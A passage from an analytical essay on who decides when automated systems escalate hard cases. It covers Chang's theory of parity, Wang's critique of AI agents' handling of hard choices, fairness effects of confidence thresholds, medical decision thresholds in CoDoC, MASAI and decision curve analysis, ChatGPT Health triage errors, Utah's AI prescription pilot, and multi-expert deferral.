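2. A+, an improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B because it is better than A, but step 3 rules that out. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Some philosophers conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang disagrees, because people choose rationally between careers or places to live, and she thinks rational choice requires comparison. A thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie, so the two kinds of pleasure can be compared. On her account, options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, and the difference between them is real but favours neither.

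To apply the test to the woman's screenshot, suppose the network could blur the man's face, which slightly improves the option of leaving the post up. If the two options had been equally good, blurring would make leaving the post up the better one. So if a well-informed reviewer still finds neither better, the options were not equally good. The argument is weakest in moving from desserts to moderation, since nobody has the authority over this question that people have over their own taste. Chang replies that people need only be certain enough to act, and admits that this is harder when more is at stake. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices always result from ignorance.

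The distinction affects what one may do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on AI, Chang compares a choice under uncertainty to a choice between two black boxes, where flipping a coin is acceptable. But if a program estimates a 60 percent chance of a threat, there is some evidence to go on, and a reviewer who can open the conversation should read it first. A coin flip makes sense once the evidence favours neither option and looking for more is not worth the effort. Chang holds that when options are on a par, the relation between them never justifies a coin flip, though an outside reason such as saving time might. Flipping a coin over the screenshot would treat silencing the woman and exposing the man as interchangeable.

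Chang thinks that a person can instead commit to an option. Ordinary reasons come from facts outside us, and when options are on a par, these reasons don't settle the choice. By committing to some feature of an option, the person can create a further reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may then have most reason to become a philosopher rather than a lawyer, which was not true before. A machine might predict the commitment, but its prediction would not create the reason. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's view that if machines act on such predictions when no person has committed, their values and ours will diverge.

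This is the strongest case that escalation gives a value choice to the people who should make it. If two options are on a par, there is no correct trade-off to write down until somebody commits to one. This is a reply to critics who say that the organisation has already made the trade-off and hidden it in a threshold. But the argument covers only cases of parity, and it needs a system that can find them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's attempt to build one, a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. In its recruitment example, the system passes a hard choice between candidates to the hiring committee, whose answer also changes how the system treats later candidates. The committee has thereby made a rule for those later candidates, who have the usual interest in knowing the rule and being able to dispute it.

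### Whether a hurried reviewer commits

People facing a hard choice can also do what Chang calls drifting, which is choosing an option deliberately but without standing behind it. Her example is someone who goes to law school because it is the path of least resistance, or to please their parents. *Hard Choices* treats drifting as no less rational than committing, since neither goes against one's reasons. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she allows that people may drift and adds, "But that would be a shame." So under her theory, a reviewer can commit to an option but doesn't have to.

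Forty seconds may be long enough to commit, but only if the reviewer notices that there is a choice, sees what is in conflict, and is free to act on it. Suppose the network did escalate the woman's screenshot. The reviewer sees the image, a score of 98 percent and instructions to remove threats. Removing the post takes one click, while leaving it up means writing an explanation to a supervisor. Most reviewers would probably remove it, and this would be drift almost by definition. The outcome then depends on whatever made removal the easy option, such as the instructions, the score or the screen layout.

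An auditor could look for evidence that a reviewer committed rather than drifted. A reviewer who committed can usually name the feature that decided the case and will tend to give it the same weight next time. One who drifted has no such reason, and might decide the opposite way later the same day without any change of mind. Written reasons would help the auditor only a little, because people are good at making them up afterwards.

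Chang's account also concerns commitments people make for themselves. These commitments need nobody else's recognition, and a person can drop them a moment later. A contract moderator's commitment to free expression may give the moderator a reason to leave the screenshot up, but it is unclear why the woman's former partner should accept that reason. A hiring committee is in a better position because it has authority to set its firm's priorities. The argument therefore favours sending cases of parity to someone who has the authority to speak for the organisation and time to think, and the next available moderator rarely has both.

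### Wang's reply

Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that current AI agents miss hard choices but doubts that a human in the loop is a general remedy. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is preferred and they are not equal, which the small-improvement test can reveal. Chang uses the word differently, for values that have no common unit. Wang's category includes parity, but Wang does not think every choice in it demands commitment. For example, someone torn between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can happily flip a coin.

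Wang's "Identification Problem" is that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot recognise incommensurable options. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores. The planner in a self-driving car does this with safety, comfort and progress, using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Suppose a moderation agent weighs safety against free expression. It scores removing the woman's screenshot at 8 for safety and 2 for expression, and leaving it up at 3 and 7. The last column below shows the total for removal after a small improvement raises its safety score to 8.5.

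| Weight on safety | Remove | Leave up | Remove, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.25 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

An agent with any one of these rows always gets an answer, because any number is larger than, smaller than or equal to another. At equal weights the options tie, and the small improvement breaks the tie. The agent therefore cannot represent the judgement that neither option is better even after the improvement.

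The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some alternative matches or beats it on every objective. Both options for the screenshot survive, but this does not show that the choice is hard. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both survive, since each achieves something the other does not. Options that are equally good overall can also survive together. Measuring the agent's uncertainty does not identify hard choices either, because an even split can come from missing information, equality or incommensurability.

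Large language models can label a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang argues that they imitate a decision-maker without weighing any objectives of their own. Training them to label hard choices would require people who can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference and doubt, and Wang thinks too few can. This standard seems too strict for escalation. A model can pass posts to a person without weighing anything itself, as long as it flags enough of the right ones. The self-driving dilemmas in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment offered only slight evidence that models do this.

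Wang thinks three problems follow:

- **Blockage.** Ethicists could agree completely about which values matter and also agree that no exact set of weights is correct. An agent that needs exact weights cannot be aligned with that view.
- **Untrustworthiness.** Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. We would distrust a student who found this easy, and may feel the same about a machine.
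- **Unreliability.** Developers often train agents on records of what people chose. Someone who went to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it at random or talked themselves into it, and the record looks the same.

The unreliability problem applies directly to content moderation, where a log of past removals does not show which decisions the moderators found hard. The worry about trust is weaker, because Wang concedes that people have long been content to let simpler algorithms decide for them without asking whether the algorithms find anything hard.

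Wang quotes Chang's proposal that a machine facing a hard choice "should halt its processing and await human input". Wang objects that a self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to spread risk among road users, and that handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and cause accidents. Trading, healthcare and military systems may have the same problem. A social network can wait hours for a human decision, but its reviewers already leave a thousand posts a day unread.

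Wang sketches an alternative agent with several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the objectives, that treats a choice as settled only when all the sets agree. This builds on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. In the table, the 40 percent row favours leaving the screenshot up and the 60 percent row favours removing it, so the agent would flag the case as hard. The two rows still disagree after the small improvement, as the test requires.

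Wang has not tested the design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than an ordinary agent. Somebody must also decide which weights are reasonable. If the designer allowed only weights between 55 and 65 percent on safety, every set would favour removal and no person would see the screenshot. Setting that range is as much a value choice as setting a threshold, although the range would be easier to publish and argue about.

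After an agent flags a hard case, the case still has to be decided, which Wang calls the "Resolution Problem". A person can decide it, the agent can pick at random, or the agent can revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as people do when they deliberate. Wang knows of no AI that can revise its objectives as people can, and is unsure whether anyone should build one. Such an agent might adopt goals its makers never wanted, would be harder to interpret, and would make choices that people may want to make themselves. Picking at random is easy and sometimes fair, but it makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the decision.

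### Who is affected when confidence decides

Most systems still select cases by confidence, and this affects some groups of people more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets, let them decline the cases they were least sure about, and measured accuracy on the rest. In one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent on the group the model had served worst, but from 77 to 95 percent on the next-worst group. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as the model declined more cases.

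The models had learned shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then confidently miss the fluid in a patient who has no tube, possibly because nobody has diagnosed the condition yet. Raising the threshold removes doubtful predictions but keeps these confident mistakes. For a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, Jones and colleagues proved that a higher threshold improves accuracy for a group if the model was initially right about more than half of that group, and reduces it if the model was right about less than half. When they trained models to do as well as possible on the worst-served group, declining cases helped every group, but this method needs data on who belongs to which group. The study did not include human reviewers, so it did not measure how accurate the final decisions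 would be. It suggests that a system may fail to escalate the patients who most need a doctor to read their X-ray.

A system can also escalate too many cases of one kind. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (*Too Much of the Same*, 2026) used X-rays in which collapsed lungs made up 3.21 percent of the training data. When they set the system to escalate about a tenth of all cases, it escalated between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed lungs, depending on the method. This is compatible with the results of Jones and colleagues, because a model may assign low confidence to its predictions about an unfamiliar group or high confidence to wrong ones.

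A queue made up mostly of one kind of case, such as collapsed lungs, can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people online to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72 percent of the time when half of the images were smooth, but only 62 percent of the time when nine in ten were. In the lopsided queues, the longer the run of identical answers before a participant switched, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. Participants may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves. The researchers call this explanation exploratory, and radiologists might behave differently. Still, the result challenges the threshold formula's assumption that a reviewer's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system sends.

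Deferring cases based on a model's confidence does not always produce large disparities between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions and were set to decline about a fifth of cases. They declined 19 to 22 percent in every gender group. The rate rose with age, from 15–18 percent in the younger school years to 22–29 percent in the older ones. The paper does not classify this as unfair, on the grounds that no group is declined more often than the difficulty of its cases warrants. Equalizing the rates would require a separate threshold for each age group.

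Whether equal rates are desirable depends on what escalation does for the person concerned. It gets a patient a doctor's attention, but it may mostly delay a loan applicant's decision. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider lenders whose system withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those applications to a loan officer. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records would be sent to an officer more often, wait longer and depend more on which officer they got, although the officer can't predict repayment any better than the model can. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such an uncertainty threshold can discriminate unlawfully under the UK's Equality Act 2010 even though it mentions no group. They think it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, but leave open whether this would lead to better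 decisions.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a statistical test. The system declines to predict for a subgroup only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. Unlike a confidence score, the test distinguishes a shortage of data from a genuine split in the data. The drawback is that the system still makes predictions about small subgroups from very little evidence.

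### Whose labels make a post doubtful

In content moderation, a program's confidence also depends on whose judgements it learned from. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier findings on how much raters agree, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.5 among raters of Wikipedia comments and only 0.38 among researchers who already knew a definition of hate speech. In another dataset, African American and LGBTQ raters found comments more toxic than a control group did.

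Such disagreement doesn't always come from carelessness or missing information. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts in which annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. On posts at the border between hateful and merely offensive, 73 percent of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators apparently saw the same evidence but drew the line in different places.

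The paper then compares models trained on the majority label, on the spread of labels, and on each annotator's labels separately. None of these methods fixed the low accuracy on the border posts, but the model trained on each annotator's labels did have suitably low confidence on them. A company that trains on majority labels may therefore get a model that is confident about posts on which people disagree, and its threshold will keep those posts from reaching reviewers.

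Disagreement between models is a possible substitute signal, but it is noisy. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that models disagreed more often about posts that had divided human annotators, but they also often disagreed about posts on which the annotators were unanimous. A design like Wang's would have to ensure that its models differed only in how they weigh the objectives, not in how accurately they interpret the text.

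The post under the photo of the mosque shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Suppose the program's score equals the share of raters who would call the post a threat, and that half of Muslim raters and 2 percent of the others would call it one. If 5 percent of the raters are Muslim, the score is 4.4 percent and the post stays up without review. If half the raters are Muslim, the score is 26 percent and the post goes to a reviewer. The network's threshold is the same in both cases, and whoever recruited the raters may not know it exists.

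## Setting the threshold in medicine

Medicine comes closer than most fields to stating the trade-off behind a threshold. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows who had the disease, so researchers can count both missed cases and false alarms. Doctors have also had a published method for deriving thresholds from harms and benefits since 1980.

### When treatment is worth the risk

Suppose that treating a patient who has a disease does an amount of good B, and treating a patient who doesn't have it does an amount of harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

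p > H/(B + H), which is the same as p > 1/(1 + B/H).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10 percent. Among ten patients with exactly that risk, one has the disease, so a doctor who treats at 10 percent accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each needed one. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models in nested case–control studies* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent. The cost-ratio formula for escalation has no "plus one" because every review takes labour, whatever the answer, while a procedure counts as a harm here only if the patient didn't need it.

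Doctors can also order a test before they decide. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for this choice. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result. An escalation band has the same structure, with a reviewer in place of the test.

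For example, suppose B is 9, H is 1, and a test detects 90 percent of disease, correctly clears 90 percent of healthy patients and does 0.05 of harm. Testing everyone and treating those who test positive gains 8.1 × p and loses 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.05. Testing is better than doing nothing when p is above about 2 percent, and better than treating everyone when p is below about 47 percent. If the test did 0.5 of harm, testing would be the best option only when p was between about 7 and 22 percent. If it did 0.72, the two thresholds would meet at 10 percent and testing would never be worthwhile.

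Pauker and Kassirer take their numbers from data on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. Such data can show how often a blood thinner causes bleeding, but not how many bleeds a patient should accept to avoid one stroke. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values. B and H can reflect those values, but a doctor can set both numbers without asking the patient.

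### Net benefit on 1,000 patients

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which uses the threshold probability to judge whether a prediction model improves decisions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the central formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have it. The weight w is the odds at the threshold, so a threshold of 10 percent gives a weight of 1/9 and a threshold of 20 percent gives 1/4. In counts, the net benefit is the number of true positives minus w times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of patients.

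Imagine 1,000 patients, 64 of whom have a cancer that a biopsy would find. A model estimates each patient's risk, and doctors biopsy everyone whose risk is at or above a threshold.

| | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 236 | 124 |
| Cancers found | 56 | 44 |
| Cancers missed | 8 | 20 |
| Unnecessary biopsies | 180 | 80 |
| Net benefit of using the model | 0.056 − 0.180/9 = 0.036 | 0.044 − 0.080/4 = 0.024 |
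| Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone | −0.040 | −0.170 |

A net benefit of 0.036 is equivalent to finding 36 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. The two columns weigh an unnecessary biopsy differently, so they don't show that 10 percent is the better threshold. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 percent finds 12 more cancers and adds 100 unnecessary biopsies, or about eight per cancer. That is worthwhile for people who would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, but not for people who would accept only four. The nine-to-one ratio applies only to patients whose risk is right at the 10 percent threshold. Among all patients above it, there are about three unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found.

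A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds, so researchers have to choose a range instead of a single value. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5 to 50 percent, which correspond to ratios of unnecessary to needed interventions from 19:1 to 1:1.

*Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent because they are above the usual rate of bleeding after a tonsillectomy (0.8 to 3.5 percent) and below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Publishing these reasons is good practice, but the first is based on how common bleeding is rather than how bad it is. If the intervention were only closer observation, some parents might want it for a child with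 a 3 percent risk.

### CoDoC, which learns when to ask a clinician

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Google researchers Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues present CoDoC, which decides, for each medical image, whether to rely on an AI model's diagnosis or pass the image to clinicians. Hospitals often cannot alter an approved diagnostic model, so the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small second model alongside it. The second model learns from the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses in past cases. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each confidence score, and escalates cases where the clinicians do better.

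The system optimises a mix of sensitivity and specificity, and a single parameter sets how much each counts. The researchers ran it on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the version below, escalated scans went through the usual British process, in which two readers assess a scan and a third may settle disagreements.

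| | Share of cancers found | Share of women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Usual process, no AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports 25 percent fewer false positives, but the rates in the table show a drop closer to 20 percent.

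In this group, the first CoDoC setting finds about 14 more cancers than the usual process and recalls about 250 more women who don't have cancer, roughly 18 per additional cancer. Compared with the second setting, it finds about 11 more cancers and recalls about 460 more women who don't have cancer, or 41 per additional cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the first setting as more sensitive "at non-inferior specificity". Their margin for "non-inferior" was five percentage points, which would be about 1,270 women in this group. They thus present a choice about how many women to alarm unnecessarily as a statistical convention.

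The researchers set the diagnostic AI's own threshold at the mean of two others, one at which it matched the clinicians' sensitivity and one at which it matched their specificity. They say they wanted to reflect the trade-off clinicians already made, and they cite earlier work that did the same. This makes the comparison fair, but it carries over the clinicians' existing balance whether or not that balance was right. The researchers leave the final setting to each health system, which could choose to find more cancers, recall fewer women or save more of its clinicians' time. Google DeepMind (2023) described the research as concerning a "hypothetical medical setting", so no patient's care depended on these settings.

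CoDoC did not always help. The team also tested it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using X-rays from almost 24,000 people screened in Dhaka. It improved specificity for three of the systems, by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points. For the two strongest systems, CoDoC added little even when the researchers trained it on the test cases, so no rule based on confidence could have helped much. A clinic that still sent those systems' doubtful X-rays to a radiologist would need a reason other than accuracy in detecting tuberculosis, such as the chance that the radiologist might notice other diseases that the software ignores.

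### MASAI, which decides who gets a second reader

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a different division of work on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard process or to one in which a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read every scan, and a second also read those that scored 10.

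Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the program was calibrated to give each score to roughly a tenth of scans. The cut-off therefore reserved second readings for a fixed share of scans and did not correspond to any stated probability of cancer. The researchers' published reason for the cut-off was that, in earlier studies, 87 to 90 percent of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. Critics can also use their results to examine other cut-offs. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer per 14 scans with a score of 10, one per 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and about one per 5,000 with lower scores. Giving scans with scores of 8 or 9 a second reading would have taken 6,351 more readings, to find any cancers the first reader had missed in a group with 30 known cancers.

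*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening detected 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. False positives were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the last scan seemed clear, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

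On these figures, saving work did not reduce accuracy. But the researchers could not know that beforehand, and they had to declare in advance how much worse the AI-supported process could be before they would call it a failure. They set the limit at 20 percent more interval cancers, "considering the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". They name the trade-off but give no calculation for choosing 20 percent rather than 10.

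At that limit, the AI-supported process would save about 52 hours of a radiologist's time for each additional interval cancer. A 20 percent increase over the standard group's rate would be about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The process saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, or 1,840 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. The observed rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the confidence interval extends to an 18 percent increase, so the result only narrowly rules out the 20 percent limit.

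The radiologists kept real discretion. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1 percent, unless it was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39 percent of these women. This is far from the habitual approval that can develop when people confirm a machine's proposals all day. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to radiologists limits false positives. They also give a reason unrelated to accuracy, which is that it satisfies existing legal requirements.

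The women learned about the trial from invitation letters and text messages, and the ethics authority waived written consent. Anyone could opt out and have two readers as usual, and 172 of the 106,106 women did.

### Alerts that interrupt someone

A radiologist works through a list of scans, but an alert on a hospital ward calls a nurse away from another patient. In an invented example, a system predicts which of 1,000 patients will deteriorate within a day, and 20 of them do. At a threshold of 15 percent, the system sends 50 alerts, 11 of them for patients who deteriorate. At 5 percent, it sends 120 alerts and catches 16 of these patients. The lower threshold finds five more patients but adds 65 false alarms, or 13 for each extra patient. A 5 percent threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each extra patient, so the lower threshold scores higher on the net benefit formula.

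Suppose the nurses respond promptly to all 50 alerts at the higher threshold, but to only half of the 120 at the lower one. They then reach 11 of the deteriorating patients in time at the higher threshold and 8 at the lower one. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but on a busy ward each false alarm makes it less likely that someone will answer the next real one. A hospital has to count how often staff respond at each threshold, because a model's accuracy figures don't show this effect.

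A threshold that works in one hospital may also produce different numbers of misses and false alarms in another. Dvijotham and colleagues applied their mammography model, trained on British and American scans, to women at an American screening centre that was new to it, and its accuracy clearly dropped. After they retrained the escalation rule on 8,783 local cases, CoDoC again did better than either the model or the radiologists alone. A hospital that uses an alert's default threshold without retuning it on local cases accepts a trade-off that may differ from the one the supplier tested.

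### Chatbots that send patients to a doctor

When a health chatbot tells someone to go to the emergency department, the escalation happens only if the patient goes. If the chatbot fails to give that advice, the case may not reach any clinician.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within weeks researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine had evaluated its safety. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes this as the product's first independent safety evaluation. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. According to TechBriefly (2026), the researchers then ran each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance coverage, for 960 interactions in total.

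Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure, both of which can kill quickly, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It also sent roughly 65 percent of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026). In one case, the chatbot correctly described the danger in its explanation but still advised waiting.

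Both errors move patients towards the middle option, an ordinary medical appointment, even though one is careless and the other overcautious. The chatbot in effect applies two thresholds, one between staying at home and seeing a doctor and another between seeing a doctor and going to the emergency department. The first seems too low and the second too high. A single instruction to "be more careful" might lower both, which would catch more emergencies but send even more healthy people to the doctor. Patients have no threshold to look up and see only the advice they receive. The scenarios were written for the test, and real patients may describe their symptoms more or less clearly.

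### Utah's rules for automated prescriptions

Utah has published much more about its own experiment. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the AI must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review. These criteria cover more than a confidence score does, but someone still has to decide what counts as "complex".

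The amount of human review is harder to establish. Healthesystems reports that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes advance checks on the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which could mean many times more reviews. A patient who read both accounts could not tell whether a doctor would see their renewal.

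In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement so late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state continued the pilot, but in May it published its reasoning on one contested question.

That question was whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full health record. Pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has collected, but may not reveal failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), compared a strict requirement, no requirement and a middle course. It recommended the middle course, under which Doctronic must ask for the record or offer a free telehealth appointment, but may still renew the prescription if the patient declines both. The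 Office argued that a strict rule would add little safety, because the drugs for which a full record matters most were already ineligible, and that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without one. It warned that a strict rule would reduce access and could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since by one estimate 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

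This comes close to a stated trade-off because it is written down, with reasons, and an office answers for it. The Office included evidence against its own position, conceding that missing information matters most in chronic care, which is what Doctronic provides. The weak point is how the Office weighs risks and benefits. It calls the additional safety of a strict rule "modest" without estimating it, and sets against it the roughly 125,000 American deaths a year that researchers associate with patients not taking their medication. It was not known whether the service reduces such deaths. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits, and a clinician still had to authorise every renewal. The Office also counts the data that the pilot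 will produce as a reason to accept the remaining risk, although current patients would bear that risk and most of the benefit from the data would go to future patients.

The memo also describes changes the Office proposed after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list. For two blood thinners and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposed a set of questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. A rule like this involves no probability, so patients can see which answer led to the escalation and which answers would avoid it.

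The Office also asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The clause would have left patients in a very weak position to dispute a harmful renewal. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that by October the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI had joined the experiment and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

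### What patients can do with a published threshold

Publication does let people dispute these choices, but mainly people with expertise and an official position. The Utah board members knew what flecainide does and had the standing to get an answer. A patient in Utah can ask for a physician or refuse to share a record, but these options give patients some control only over their own renewal. Patients can also send the Office feedback on the rules, with no promise of a reply.

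Patients could have much more say over decisions that affect only themselves. *Decision curve analysis* defines the threshold probability as the lowest risk at which "a doctor or patient" would choose to intervene, and patients need not all have the same threshold. In the biopsy example, a patient with a 13 percent risk gets a biopsy under one policy and not under the other. If the doctor explains her risk to her, and that a 10 percent threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, she can decide for herself and treat the published threshold as a default. She can't make that comparison if the hospital publishes the threshold but nobody tells her her own risk.

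This does not work when the threshold allocates something that patients share, such as a second radiologist or a nurse's attention. A few women can opt out of single reading with little effect on anyone else, but if most of them did, the saving in radiologists' time would disappear. The threshold therefore has to be set for everyone at once, and the people it affects can influence it only by taking part in that decision. In their published reason for the 20 percent limit, the MASAI researchers mention workload and interval cancers, but not what the women would accept. A screening programme could find out by asking a panel of women who attend whether they would accept one more missed cancer in exchange for saving 52 hours of a radiologist's time.

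## Choosing who decides in content moderation and threat reporting

A hospital that wants a second opinion on a mammogram asks another radiologist with much the same training and duties, but a social network can send a doubtful post to a contract moderator, a specialist in threats, a manager who looks after big advertisers, or the police. These people know different things, have different powers and answer to different employers, so when the network picks one, it also picks whose judgement and interests will count.

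### Putting a price on each reviewer

Computer scientists usually treat this as a question of cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, extend the joint training of a predictor and an escalation rule to a team of experts. The system loses 1 point if it decides a case itself and gets it wrong. If it passes the case on, it pays the cost of the chosen expert, which might be

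α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β.

Here α is the weight of a mistake and β is the expert's fee. An expert's expected loss is α times their error rate plus β, and the system should choose whoever has the lowest expected loss.

One example is "Friday. You'll regret it.", which the program scored at 60 percent. The error rates below are invented, and the fee for one review by a contract moderator is set at 1.

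| Who decides | Chance of a mistake | Fee | Cost if a mistake weighs 20 | Cost if a mistake weighs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 40% | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Contract moderator | 15% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Threat specialist | 5% | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The network sends the post to the contract moderator when a mistake has a weight of 20 and to the specialist when it has a weight of 40. The switch comes at 30, where the specialist's lower error rate exactly offsets the higher fee. So the weight of a mistake helps determine whether the network escalates a post, and it also determines who receives it.

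Without workload limits, the best expert could end up with every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore cap the number of cases each reviewer can receive. Their system estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns the cases to make the total cost of mistakes as low as the caps allow. In tests on bank fraud with nine simulated analysts, it cut that cost by an average of 8.4 percent. Under such a system, the reviewer you get depends partly on which other cases arrived with yours. If two users need a specialist who has one free slot, the user whose case would benefit less from the specialist gets the contract moderator.

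The formula can accommodate some local knowledge, because the cost it assigns to an expert may vary from case to case. A moderator who grew up with the slang in a post could have a low error rate on posts like it. But the network could learn this only from enough of that moderator's past decisions on such posts, each marked right or wrong. A decision counts as right if it matches a recorded answer that somebody supplied. If the company's policy team supplies the answers, a moderator who thinks the team misjudges threats against Muslims will have a high error rate. As with the raters who disagreed about hateful posts, nobody can tell from the numbers who had the better case.

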